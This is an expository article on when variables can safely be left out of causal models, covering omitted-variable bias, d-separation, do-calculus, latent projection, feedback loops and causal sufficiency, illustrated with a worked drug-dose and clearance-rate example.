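# Causal sufficiency, Markov blankets and exogeneity as criteria for omitting variables from a model

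## What goes wrong when a model leaves a variable out

A mathematical model of a hospital ward, an economy or a power grid leaves out some of the real system's quantities, which are called omitted variables. Most omissions do no harm. For example, a model can predict a patient's blood pressure without including the colour of the tablets. Other omissions produce bias, a systematic error in the model's answer that more data of the same kind will not remove. Statisticians, researchers on causal inference and econometricians have each worked out formal conditions for telling harmless omissions from harmful ones. The best known, which do not all protect against the same mistake, are causal sufficiency (no common cause is missing), Markov blankets (sets of variables that make all others useless for predicting a target) and exogeneity (the modeller can ignore where an input came from).

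The PREDICT study in New Zealand fitted a model of five-year cardiovascular risk to the primary-care records of over 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model gives a risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers it to 8%. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference mostly to a variable missing from the model, such as past episodes of hypertension, which led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the patient's risk. The 8% is therefore no reason for her to stop taking her pills, though the 11% may be a good estimate for women like her who take them.

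### Graphs, and the difference between seeing and setting

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. The graphs here are acyclic unless stated otherwise, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that modellers make their assumptions by leaving arrows out, because a missing arrow means there is no direct effect, while an arrow only allows for an effect that could turn out to be zero.

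A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. A third variable on a path between X and Y is a common cause if it affects both, and is called a confounder when it distorts an estimated effect. Past hypertension is such a variable in the PREDICT case. If X affects the third variable and it affects Y, it is a mediator, as the level of a drug in the blood is between the dose and a side effect. If both of its neighbours on the path affect it, it is a collider. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a covid-19 app that attracts people who exercise little and people with symptoms, which makes use of the app a collider. Users who exercise a lot have often joined because they felt ill, so among users exercise looks like a risk factor for infection even if it has no effect.

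Two ideas from probability go with the graph. Conditional independence means that once some variables are known, learning a second variable says nothing more about a third. If a dose causes side effects only through the blood level, then among patients with the same blood level the dose is no further help in predicting side effects. Marginalising means removing a variable from a probability model by summing or integrating over its values:

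P(x, y) = Σᵤ P(x, y, u)

Dropping U this way involves no mistake in probability, and the result is exactly right for the remaining variables, which is part of why the problem is easy to miss.

The trouble starts when the question is about an intervention. P(y | x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x. An intervention, written do(x), sets X to x from outside and cuts X off from its usual causes. Pearl defines it as replacing the equation that determines X with the constant x and leaving every other equation in the model unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of Y in the altered model.

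The probability of Y given an observed value of X can differ by almost 1 from its probability when X is set to that value. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives about the smallest possible example, with a machine-checked proof. U is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and X and Y both copy U. Observing X = 1 therefore implies that Y = 1, but setting X to 1 changes neither U nor Y, so Y = 1 still has probability p. If p is 0.1%, Y = 1 has probability 100% when X = 1 is observed and 0.1% when X is set to 1.

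### A drug dose and a missing clearance rate

A slightly richer example has an actual effect in it as well as a common cause. Let X be the dose of a drug, Y its level in the blood, and U the patient's clearance rate, meaning how fast the body removes the drug. All are measured from their averages, so X = 3 means three units above the average dose. The hospital's records contain X and Y but not U. The system works as follows:

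X = U + e

Y = 2X − 2U + e′

The term e covers everything else that affects the doctors' choice of dose, and e′ covers everything else that affects the blood level. U, e and e′ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An extra unit of dose raises the level by 2, an extra unit of clearance lowers it by 2, and doctors give more to patients who clear the drug fast. The round numbers are artificial, but dose and clearance do become correlated when doctors adjust doses towards a target blood level.

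An analyst now regresses Y on X, fitting the straight line that best predicts the level from the dose. Its slope is Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). The variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2. Substituting the first equation into the second cancels U and leaves Y = 2e + e′, so Y has variance 5 and its covariance with X is 2. The slope is therefore 1, and the variance left around the line is 5 − 2 = 3.

Setting the dose gives a different result because it replaces the first equation with X = x. The level is then 2x − 2U + e′, where U has the same distribution as in the whole population, so the slope is 2 and the variance is 4 + 1 = 5.

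Suppose levels above 8 are toxic and the dose is 3.

| | Doctors chose dose 3 | Someone set dose 3 from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance U: mean, variance | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Blood level Y: mean, variance | 3, 3 | 6, 5 |
| Chance that Y exceeds 8 | about 0.2% | about 19% |

The model without U puts the risk at one in five hundred, and it is really closer to one in five. This isn't a case of stretching a model beyond its data, since about one patient in sixty gets a dose of 3 or more. The first row of the table has the explanation. A patient whose doctor chose dose 3 probably clears the drug fast, and that is why the dose was tolerable. A patient who gets dose 3 by decree is an average patient. In formulas:

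P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u)

U is continuous here, so integrals replace the sums. The physiology, P(y | x, u), is the same in both lines, and only the weights on U differ.

The analyst could not have detected the omission by examining the fitted line more closely. Pearl distinguishes a regression residual from a disturbance, and the example shows why the distinction matters. The disturbance is the real influence of everything left out of the equation for Y, here −2U + e′. It has variance 5 and is negatively correlated with the dose. The residual is what remains after fitting, Y − X. It has variance 3 and, by construction, no correlation with the dose, so a plot of residuals against doses would show no sign of the problem.

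More patients or more computing power would not help either. Suppose that in a second hospital clearance plays no part, the dose has variance 2, and Y = X plus independent noise of variance 3. Its records would have the same distribution as the first hospital's, but there the slope of 1 is the true effect of setting the dose. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove more generally that if two states of the world produce the same distribution of data but have different true answers, no method of estimation can converge on the right answer in both. With enough data, the estimates would have to concentrate around two different values under a single distribution, which is impossible.

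Because the doctors compensate exactly for clearance, U and Y are uncorrelated in the records. An analyst who later obtained U and checked whether it correlates with the blood level would find no correlation and might discard U as irrelevant, even though it is a confounder. Pearl argues that correlations alone cannot define confounding, and mentions that a mediator can correlate with both X and Y without confounding anything.

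### The omitted-variable bias formula

For linear models the size of the error has a simple expression. Suppose

Y = βX + γU + e′

where e′ is uncorrelated with X and U. The regression of Y on both X and U (the "long" regression) has slope β on X. To find what the "short" regression on X alone gives, take the covariance of both sides with X:

Cov(X, Y) = β Var(X) + γ Cov(X, U)

and divide by Var(X):

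short slope = β + γδ, where δ = Cov(X, U) / Var(X)

The bias is γδ, where γ is the coefficient of the omitted variable in the long regression and δ is the slope from regressing the omitted variable on the included one. Statisticians also call this Cochran's formula. In the dose example, γ = −2 and δ = 1/2, so the bias is −1 and the short slope is 2 − 1 = 1, as before.

The bias is zero if either factor is zero, so the clearance rate could be left out if it had no effect on the blood level or no relation to the dose. If a hospital assigned doses by lottery, clearance would be unrelated to dose, and the short regression would find slope 2 and residual variance 5, the same as setting the dose. The formula is also useful when U is not in the data, because an expert often knows the signs of both factors. Fast clearance lowers the level and goes with higher doses, so the short slope must be too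 low.

The formula gives the gap between two regressions, but it doesn't show which of them is closer to the causal effect. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) stresses that the related theorem on long and short regressions is pure algebra, which cannot hold a variable constant in the world. The short regression is sometimes the better one, so including every available variable is not a safe default. For example, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, describe studies of smoking in pregnancy and infant death. Birthweight is strongly associated with both, but that is not enough reason to adjust for it, because smoking itself affects birthweight. Analysts who do adjust for it find that among low-weight babies, those of smokers die less often.

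*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the formula well beyond linear models. The bias becomes the product of a scale factor, which the analyst can compute from the data, and three quantities that nobody can compute without U: how much of the remaining variation in the outcome U accounts for, how much of the variation in the treatment it accounts for, and how strongly the two resulting errors are correlated. By assuming limits on these three quantities, the analyst can bound the bias without measuring U. In the dose example the scale factor is √(3/2), about 1.22. An analyst who assumes only that clearance accounts for at most half the variation in doses can conclude that the bias is no larger than 1.22 in either direction, so the true slope lies between about −0.2 and 2.2. This range is wide, but it contains the correct value. The limit of one half has to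 come from knowledge of how doctors prescribe, because it cannot be estimated from the records.

### Safe to omit for what?

Leaving out the clearance rate, U, was not a mistake for a laboratory that wants to predict blood levels from the doses doctors choose. At dose 3, the average level is 3 and only about one patient in five hundred exceeds 8, as the model without U predicts. Including U would usefully cut the variance around the prediction from 3 to 1, but there is no bias for it to remove. Whether a variable is safe to omit therefore depends on the task, and at least three tasks need to be distinguished.

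One task is predicting under unchanged conditions. Hernán and colleagues note that once people have chosen the inputs and the output, this needs no causal knowledge, only data, an algorithm and a measure of success, and that anyone can check the accuracy in the population studied. Pearl writes that standard statistics copes "so long as experimental conditions remain the same", and those conditions include the habits of the people who choose X. Van Geloven and colleagues retell a well-known case of an algorithm that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death because hospitals had been giving those patients intensive care. The forecast was fine under current care, but using it as a reason to send them home could have killed people.

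A model can also be used to estimate a parameter of interest, the particular number the modeller needs. Whether the short regression is good enough then depends on which parameter that is. It estimates the slope among doctor-chosen doses well and the drug's effect badly, yet both slopes have the same units and the same name in the software's output. A similar problem arose in research on the cancer drug sunitinib. Higher exposure had seemed to go with slower disease progression and longer survival, which supported raising doses in patients with low concentrations. Liu and Friberg (2026), in *Time‐Dependent Bias and Prognostic Confounding in Exposure–Response Analysis of Targeted Therapies*, re-examined 165 patients with kidney cancer. They found that age and the blood protein albumin were related to both exposure and outcome, and that clearance fell over the course of treatment. The apparent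 benefit weakened when they measured exposure early, before later changes in dose and clearance could affect it.

The last is predicting the result of an action, which requires more than a correct parameter. Suppose the analyst learns that the true effect of the dose is 2 and corrects the slope, but keeps the residual variance of 3 from the old regression. The predicted chance of exceeding 8 at dose 3 is then about 12%. This is much closer to the correct 19% than the old regression's 0.2%, but it is still well short because the old residual variance was wrong too.

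An example from Chernozhukov and colleagues shows the gap between the second and third tasks more clearly. Let U have a standard normal distribution, let X = U², and let Y = θX + U. The omitted U is a common cause of X and Y and accounts for everything about both that is not already in the model. But U and U² are uncorrelated, so leaving U out does not bias the estimate of θ. Omitting U can still lead to wrong estimates of risk. Among past cases where X was 0.25, U was either 0.5 or −0.5, so Y never exceeded θX by more than 0.5. If X is instead set to 0.25 by intervention, U can take any value, and Y exceeds θX by more than 1 about 16% of the time. A forecaster relying on past cases would call that event impossible, even with a perfect estimate of θ.

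In practice, people move from the first task to the third without noticing, because forecasts are usually made to guide action. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) points out that using a prediction model to choose treatments is itself an intervention. After doctors adopt a model, its predictions can stay accurate while patients do worse than before.

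The same question arises for proofs that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such proofs from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model has to predict the effects of a given output, which is the third task. It need not be complete, so it will leave variables out. Suppose an AI system sets doses without regard to clearance, the specification allows at most a 1% chance of a level above 8, and the world model is the regression without U. The verifier would pass dose 3, because the chance predicted by the regression is well below 1%. About one patient in five would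 then get a toxic dose, even though every step of the proof was valid.

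## Reading irrelevance off a causal graph with d-separation

Showing that the clearance rate could be left out of one model but not another required equations and numbers. Often a modeller has neither and knows only which variables directly affect which. If the graph of these effects is acyclic, it is enough to justify many omissions using a rule called d-separation (the d stands for "directional"), which holds whatever equations relate the variables.

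### Chains, forks and colliders

Every variable in the middle of a path sits in one of three patterns.

In a chain, A → B → C, the middle variable is a mediator. A and C are normally dependent, but they become independent once B is known. In *On the Logic of Causal Models*, a 1988 paper, Geiger and Pearl (2013) use the example of rain, a wet pavement and a man who slips. Rain makes a slip more likely, but someone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about the chance of a slip by finding out that it rained.

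In a fork, A ← B → C, B is a common cause of A and C, which are again dependent until B is known.

In a collider, A → B ← C, conditioning on B opens the path between A and C instead of blocking it. Suppose a burst pipe can also wet the pavement. Rain and burst pipes are independent, but among wet pavements they are not, because a burst pipe would explain the water, so finding one makes rain less likely. Knowing only that someone slipped has a similar effect, since a slip is evidence of a wet pavement.

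In an acyclic graph, the joint distribution is a product of one factor per variable, P(variable | its parents), where the parents are the variables with arrows into it. For the fork A ← B → C, this product is P(b) P(a | b) P(c | b). Dividing by P(b) leaves P(a | b) P(c | b), so A and C are independent given B. For the collider A → B ← C, the product is P(a) P(c) P(b | a, c). Summing over b leaves P(a) P(c), so A and C are independent. Dividing by P(b) instead leaves the factor P(b | a, c), which involves both a and c, so A and C are generally dependent given B.

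A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains either

- a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or
- a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants (the variables reached from it by following arrows) is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. One block per path is enough.

### Seven variables in a hospital ward

The dose example needs only a few additions to show the rule at work. Kidney function K affects the clearance rate U. The dose X depends on clearance and on the doctor's prescribing habits D. Dose and clearance determine the blood level Y, which can cause side effects S, which can lead to a report R to the pharmacy:

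K → U, U → X, D → X, X → Y, U → Y, Y → S, S → R

Suppose the task is to predict the blood level from the dose and the clearance rate, P(y | x, u). Both paths from K to Y begin with a chain through U, which is known, so the model can omit kidney function. It can also omit the doctor's habits, because both paths from D to Y are blocked. Knowing the dose blocks D → X → Y. On D → X ← U → Y, the dose is a collider, so knowing it opens the path at X, but knowing the clearance rate blocks the path at U.

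Nothing blocks a direct arrow such as Y → S, so side effects are evidence about the blood level, and so is a report of them. Dropping these observations would lose information, but if nobody has observed either variable, the model can omit both. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, distinguish whether the answer depends on a variable's value from whether it depends on the variable's mechanism, meaning its probabilities given its parents. They represent the mechanism as an imaginary extra parent of the variable, and the mechanism is irrelevant if this parent is d-separated from the target. For side effects, the path (extra parent) → S ← Y is blocked because S is an unobserved collider. Predicting the blood level therefore doesn't require knowing how often high levels cause side effects.

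When we predict the level from the dose alone, without the clearance rate, the path D → X ← U → Y is open, so the doctor's habits matter. Under the equations of the dose example, if D is the only source of the term e, a dose of 3 from a doctor with average habits implies a clearance rate of 3 and an expected level of 0. The same dose from a doctor who habitually gives 3 units more than others implies average clearance and an expected level of 6.

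| What the answer depends on | Predicting Y from X and U | Predicting Y from X alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function K | nothing | value and mechanism |
| Doctor's habits D | nothing | value and mechanism |
| Clearance U | value only | value and mechanism |
| Side effects S | value only | value only |
| Report R | value only | value only |

Omitting one variable can thus make others relevant, so a modeller can't decide which variables to omit by checking each candidate only once. Rechecking them takes little computing time. The algorithm of Geiger and colleagues takes time proportional to the number of arrows to find all the variables that a given set separates from the target, and *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) describes a version that visits only the part of the graph relevant to the query.

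### Soundness, completeness and faithfulness

In *Causal Networks*, also from 1988, Verma and Pearl (2013) prove that d-separation is sound, meaning that if Z d-separates X from Y in the graph, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that the graph generates. The proof orders the variables so that causes come before effects, and assumes only that each variable is independent of all other earlier variables given its parents. It then adds the variables one at a time and derives the independence implied by each new d-separation, using four elementary properties of conditional independence. One of these properties is that if X is independent of Y and W together, it is independent of Y. The proof does not require linear equations or normal distributions.

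Geiger and Pearl prove the converse, which is called completeness. If Z does not d-separate X from Y, then X and Y are dependent given Z in at least one distribution compatible with the graph. A rule that uses only the arrows therefore cannot justify more omissions than d-separation does.

"At least one distribution" is weaker than "every distribution", and a particular system can have extra independences that its graph does not imply. Faithfulness is the assumption that it has none. The dose example violates it, because the doctors compensate exactly for clearance. The direct path from U to Y and the path through the dose add up to

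−2 + (1 × 2) = 0

so clearance and blood level are independent in the records although an arrow joins them. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, illustrate violations of faithfulness with a cancellation of the same form. It need not be exact to cause trouble. If doctors raised the dose by only 0.9 per unit of clearance, the sum would be −0.2 and the correlation about −0.09, which a small study could easily miss.

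The usual reason for assuming faithfulness is that coefficients drawn at random would almost never cancel exactly. This reason is weak when the system is regulated. Doctors who adjust doses to keep blood levels steady are trying to produce such a cancellation, and a good thermostat likewise removes the correlation between the weather and the indoor temperature.

In an example from Shachter, two fair coins are flipped and a player wins a prize if they match. Each coin alone is independent of the prize, but together they determine it, so a modeller who tested the coins one by one would discard both. Using d-separation avoids this mistake, because a set that d-separates each of two variables from the target also d-separates the pair. If the graph is correct, the modeller does not need to assume faithfulness. That assumption matters when inferring missing arrows from independences in data.

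### When including a variable creates the bias

Some analysts treat a variable as a confounder if it was measured before the treatment and correlates with both treatment and outcome. A collider can pass that test. Let A be how readily a patient complains of pain and B the severity of a liver problem, independent and each with variance 1. Both lead to clinic visits, M. Doctors give higher doses to patients who complain, and liver problems raise the blood level:

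M = A + B

X = A + e

Y = 2X + 3B + e′

The noise terms e and e′ are independent with variance 1. Apart from the direct arrow, the only path between dose and level is X ← A → M ← B → Y, which is blocked at M as long as the analysis leaves M out. Regressing Y on X alone gives a slope of 2, the true effect. Adding M, the number of earlier visits, changes the slope to 1. Among patients with equally many visits, those who complain more have healthier livers, so high doses go with low values of B and the drug appears half as strong as it is.

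Including A or B as well would block the path again, so including M does harm only when A and B are both left out. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes a case where two adjustments are each correct alone but not together. To split a treatment's effect into a direct part and a part that runs through a mediator, an analyst must adjust for one variable when estimating the treatment's effect on the mediator, and for another when estimating the effects on the outcome. Adjusting for both at once opens two colliders in a row and confounds the treatment's effect on the mediator.

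### Deleting observations and actions from a query

Pearl's do-calculus extends d-separation to interventions. Two of its three rules, rules 1 and 3, can delete a term from a query. Because do(x) cuts X off from its causes, both rules apply d-separation to a graph without the arrows into X.

Rule 1 deletes an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the graph without arrows into X. In the ward, removing the arrow D → X leaves no path from the doctor's habits to the blood level. A model of what happens when someone sets the dose can therefore omit those habits, even though they matter when predicting from doses that doctors chose.

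Rule 3 deletes an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W together d-separate Y from Z once the arrows into Z are gone as well, except that arrows stay in place for any Z variable that is an ancestor of W. Suppose a second drug suppresses the side effects. This sets S from outside and removes the arrow Y → S, after which no path joins S to the blood level. The action can go from the query, whereas an observation of side effects cannot, since it is evidence about the level.

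The exception for ancestors prevents a real error. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) represents an intervention on Z as a switch, an extra parent of Z that is either idle or set to do(z). The action is irrelevant to Y if the switch is d-separated from Y. For side effects, the path is (switch) → S ← Y, which is blocked at the collider S. But if the pharmacy has received a report, a descendant of S is known and the path is open. The absence of complaints is normally evidence of a low blood level, but not if the second drug has suppressed the symptoms.

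Removing arrows never opens a path, so whenever rule 1 lets a modeller ignore an observation of Z, rule 3 lets the modeller ignore setting Z. The reverse does not hold.

Rule 2 lets us replace an action with an observation under a similar condition. Pearl reports that the three rules are complete, meaning that if they cannot remove every do( ) from a query about an intervention, no method can answer it from passive observations and the graph alone. The effect of the dose when clearance is unmeasured is such a query, which is consistent with the two hospitals having identical records but different drug effects.

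### What an omitted variable leaves behind

A relevant variable may still have to be omitted because nobody measured it. Erasing U and its arrows from the ward's graph would be wrong, because the remaining graph would show no common cause of dose and level. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) makes the same point about restricting a graph to its observed variables, and instead uses latent projection, which preserves the causal connections that ran through the unobserved variables.

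*Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives the procedure for removing one variable V from an acyclic graph. For every pair of its neighbours A and B, before deleting V:

- if A → V → B, add A → B
- if A ← V → B, add A ↔ B
- if A ↔ V → B, add A ↔ B

Omitting a mediator leaves a direct arrow from its cause to its effect, and omitting a common cause leaves a two-headed arrow between its effects. The order in which several variables are removed does not affect the resulting graph.

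Removing only clearance from the ward's graph adds K → X, K → Y and X ↔ Y. Kidney function has become a direct cause of the blood level, which shows that "direct" only ever means direct relative to the variables in the model. Removing the report, the side effects, the doctor's habits and kidney function too leaves

X → Y, X ↔ Y

D-separation still works on a graph with two-headed arrows, where a collider is any variable at which two arrowheads meet on the path. A set of variables is causally sufficient if its graph needs no two-headed arrows.

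Modellers who use a projected graph do not have to list the variables they left out. *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017) points out that infinitely many arrangements of hidden variables could lie behind a set of observed ones, but there are only finitely many projected graphs. However, X ↔ Y looks the same whether X and Y share one weak omitted cause or fifty strong ones. An omitted collider leaves no mark on the graph, which is correct only if the collider did not influence which cases entered the records.

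### Feedback

A doctor who measures the blood level and then adjusts the dose creates a loop, X → Y → X. The soundness proof no longer applies, because the variables can't be ordered so that every cause comes before its effects.

*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that cyclic equations can have no solution or several, and that an intervention can turn a model with one solution into a model with none. Even when a solution exists, the system may never reach it. Suppose the level Y depends on the dose X through Y = 2X + e′, and the doctor cuts the dose by one unit for every unit of excess level, so that X = −Y + e. These equations have the single solution X = (e − e′)/3. But if the dose and level adjust in turn, each error in the dose is twice as large as the last and in the opposite direction, so the levels swing ever more widely.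 *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) states that a cycle of two linear effects of sizes a and b has a unique solution if ab ≠ 1, but that repeated adjustment settles only if |ab| < 1, which fails here because ab = −2.

Spirtes (2013), in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models*, work from 1995, proves that d-separation remains sound for linear loops with independent noise, and then gives a nonlinear loop where it fails. A and B are independent inputs to two variables that affect each other:

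F = G·B + e₁

G = F·A + e₂

The paths between the inputs are A → G → F ← B and A → G ← F ← B. If F and G are known, each path has a known variable in the middle of a chain, so F and G d-separate A from B. Solving the equations gives F = (e₁ + B·e₂)/(1 − AB), because each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance by AB. But A and B are still dependent given F and G, because the joint density contains a factor in 1 − AB, which does not split into a part for A and a part for B. In a linear loop the corresponding multiplier is a constant, so this dependence does not arise.

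In graphs with feedback loops, d-separation can fail even when every variable is discrete. Pearl and Dechter claimed in 1996 that it is valid for discrete loops whenever the noise terms determine a unique solution. Neal (2011), in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, refutes this with a counterexample of seven binary variables. Two of them form a loop that has a solution only if three variables further up add to an even number. The loop therefore constrains its own causes, and two of these causes become dependent although the graph separates them. Neal reports a fix from Pearl, which adds the requirement that some scheme of updating each variable from its parents always reaches the solution. The counterexample doesn't meet this requirement because the two variables in the loop can flip back and forth forever.

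Many loops disappear when the model includes time. Monday's dose affects Tuesday's level, which affects Wednesday's dose, and no arrow points backwards. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) states that unrolling a graph in this way requires every loop to pass through at least one time lag. Ordinary d-separation then applies. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, argues that in physical systems where influences take time to travel, an apparently instantaneous loop means that the model has left time out. Adding time does not settle the direction of the arrows in the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without making any of them the cause. Those arrows depend on what an experimenter holds fixed.

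Unrolling also turns unrecorded moments into omitted variables. If doctors adjust doses every six hours but the records are daily, the steps in between are missing. In *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, Boeken and Mooij (2026) warn that observing a continuous process only at certain times can destroy conditional independences and invalidate estimates of causal effects.

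Sigma-separation is a more cautious rule for loops that remain. It treats colliders as d-separation does, but a known variable in the middle of a chain or fork blocks the path only if an arrow on the path leads from it to a variable outside its own loop. In Spirtes's example, the path A → G → F ← B goes from G to F, which is in the same loop, so knowing G no longer blocks it. Knowing the collider F doesn't block it either, so the rule correctly does not imply that A and B are independent given F and G. The two rules agree on acyclic graphs. *σ-Maximal Ancestral Graphs* (2025) notes that sigma-separation implies d-separation on cyclic graphs, but not the reverse. Sigma-separation therefore justifies fewer omissions there.

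Sigma-separation requires, roughly, that the equations of each loop have a unique solution for any inputs. Under a condition of this kind, Boeken and Mooij prove that sigma-separation is sound for continuous-time systems with random noise, and derive versions of all three do-calculus rules. They also show that ordinary d-separation is enough for a class of systems with additive noise, even with loops. For variables with finitely many values, *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini, 2025) offers another criterion, p-separation, which is sound and complete for every model with at least one solution.

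### Where the missing arrows come from

All these theorems start from a graph that somebody has drawn. Geiger and Pearl describe the input as an expert's list of independence judgements, and they prove that d-separation finds every independence that follows from the list. Each missing arrow is a strong claim that either appears in the list or follows from it. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, observe that deciding whether one variable directly affects another generally means considering every other variable in the graph, and that common assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes, are often impossible to verify in practice.

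Data can contradict some missing arrows, though conditional independence is difficult to test. Other missing arrows imply nothing that the available data could contradict. Suppose the analyst in the dose example believes that doctors ignore clearance, and draws the graph without U → X. Rule 2 then implies that setting the dose has the same effect as observing it, so the analyst underestimates the toxic risk, just as the regression did. The records can't reveal the mistake, because they contain only dose and level, and the graph doesn't imply that those two are independent. The derivation is valid, but its assumption that doctors ignore clearance is false.

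## Causal sufficiency, or no omitted common causes

The analyst who drew no arrow from clearance to dose was assuming that nothing outside the records affects both the dose and the blood level. Causal sufficiency is the same assumption made for every pair of variables in a model. It is a common assumption. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind twelve mainstream algorithms for learning causal graphs from data, and none of them allows for hidden confounders.

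### What counts as an omitted common cause

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993), in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, call a set of variables causally sufficient for a population if every common cause of two or more of them is either in the set or has the same value throughout the population. A common cause of two variables must affect each by a route that does not pass through the other. Clearance affects the level both directly and through the dose, so the dose and the level alone are not causally sufficient. The doctor's habits affect the level only through the dose, so they are not a common cause.

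Taken literally, this definition is stricter than necessary. Kidney function affects clearance, which affects both dose and level, so kidney function is also a common cause of dose and level. A model of clearance, dose and level would therefore have to include kidney function, although d-separation shows that it can be omitted. Later wordings avoid this problem. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) requires only "direct" common causes to be in the set. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, requires the set to contain enough variables to screen off its members from all common causes outside it. In the example, clearance screens off dose and level from kidney function. This reading also matches the graphical test, which requires that the model need no two-headed arrows.

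An included common cause must be measured in enough detail to remove the correlation it produces between its effects. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines discuss a pool shot in which the cue ball may send two other balls into pockets. Someone who knows only that there was a collision can still learn about one ball from where the other went, because that is a clue to how the cue ball struck. Knowing the cue ball's exact momentum would remove the correlation. Similarly, suppose the hospital records only whether a patient's clearance is above or below average. Regressing the blood level on the dose and this binary variable gives a slope of about 1.47 for the dose, which is better than the 1 obtained without clearance data but still well below the true 2.

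Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, states the assumption in terms of noise. Each variable is a function of its parents and a disturbance, and the disturbances must be independent of each other. If the modeller thinks some factor in the disturbances influences two or more variables, the modeller must add it to the graph as an unmeasured variable. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) equates independent noise with the absence of unobserved confounders, and describes it as "a modeling approximation or a convenient fiction" for the real world. Strictly, though, independent noise and the absence of common causes are not equivalent.

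The textbook chapter *Hidden Variables* gives an example in which the noise terms are independent despite a hidden common cause. Z takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. X depends on whether Z is at least 2, and Y depends on X and on whether Z is odd. Whether Z is at least 2 is independent of whether it is odd, so each can be treated as part of the noise in the variable it affects, and a model of X and Y alone predicts interventions correctly. The chapter calls a set of variables like X and Y "interventionally sufficient". Every causally sufficient set is also interventionally sufficient, but exceptions like this one can't be identified from the graph alone, because many other hidden variables with the same arrows as Z would cause bias.

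Noise terms can also be dependent without an obvious common cause. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines attribute the correlation between bread prices in England and the sea level in Venice to pooling data from different times. They accept as an apparent exception the correlations between pairs of particles in quantum mechanics, which no local common cause seems able to explain. They keep the assumption elsewhere because without it, a correlation between treatment and outcome in an experiment would never require a causal explanation.

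### Causes and mediators that can stay out

A causally sufficient model can still omit most of the causes of its variables. Any cause that affects only one included variable becomes part of that variable's noise. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* illustrates this with an electrical AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on. The second input is on 40% of the time, independently of the first. Someone who can't see the second input finds that the output is on in 40% of the cases where the first input is on. The deterministic gate looks random to them, but 40% is also the correct probability that the output will be on if someone switches the first input on.

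A modeller who omits a variable that isn't a common cause can still lose detail about individual cases. El Bouchattaoui (2025), in *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data*, studies hidden risk factors that affect patients' outcomes but not their treatments. These factors don't confound the average effect, but they make patients respond differently to treatment. Existing methods estimated individual effects significantly better when given learned substitutes for the hidden factors.

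A model can omit a mediator that leads to only one included variable. For example, a model of clearance, dose and nausea needn't include the drug's blood level. But if the model also includes drowsiness, and the blood level causes both symptoms, the blood level is a common cause as well as a mediator, and omitting it breaks causal sufficiency.

Omitting a mediator can also change the form of the equations. Suppose M = X + e₁ and Y = M² + e₂. Without M, the equation for Y becomes

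Y = X² + 2Xe₁ + e₁² + e₂

where the noise is no longer just added to a function of X. *Causal Inference* (2025) points out that most causal paths contain unobserved intermediate variables, which limits the use of methods that assume additive noise.

### Truncated factorisation

In return for assuming causal sufficiency, the modeller can predict interventions from passive observations. The link is the causal Markov condition, which states that each variable, given its parents, is independent of all others except its descendants. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines prove that it holds in acyclic systems with independent noise. To predict an intervention, the modeller writes the observed distribution as a product of the factors P(variable | its parents), deletes the factors of the variables that the intervention sets, and inserts their new values in the factors that remain:

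P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over all variables outside X, with X = x

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. Pearl calls this formula the truncated factorisation, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines call their version the Manipulation Theorem. The formula is also implicit in earlier work by Robins.

In the dose example with clearance included, the observed distribution is

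P(u, x, y) = P(u) P(x | u) P(y | x, u)

All three factors can come from records that contain clearance. U has mean 0, X has mean u, Y has mean 2x − 2u, and each has variance 1. Setting the dose to 3 deletes P(x | u), which is the doctors' prescribing rule:

P(u, y | do(3)) = P(u) P(y | 3, u)

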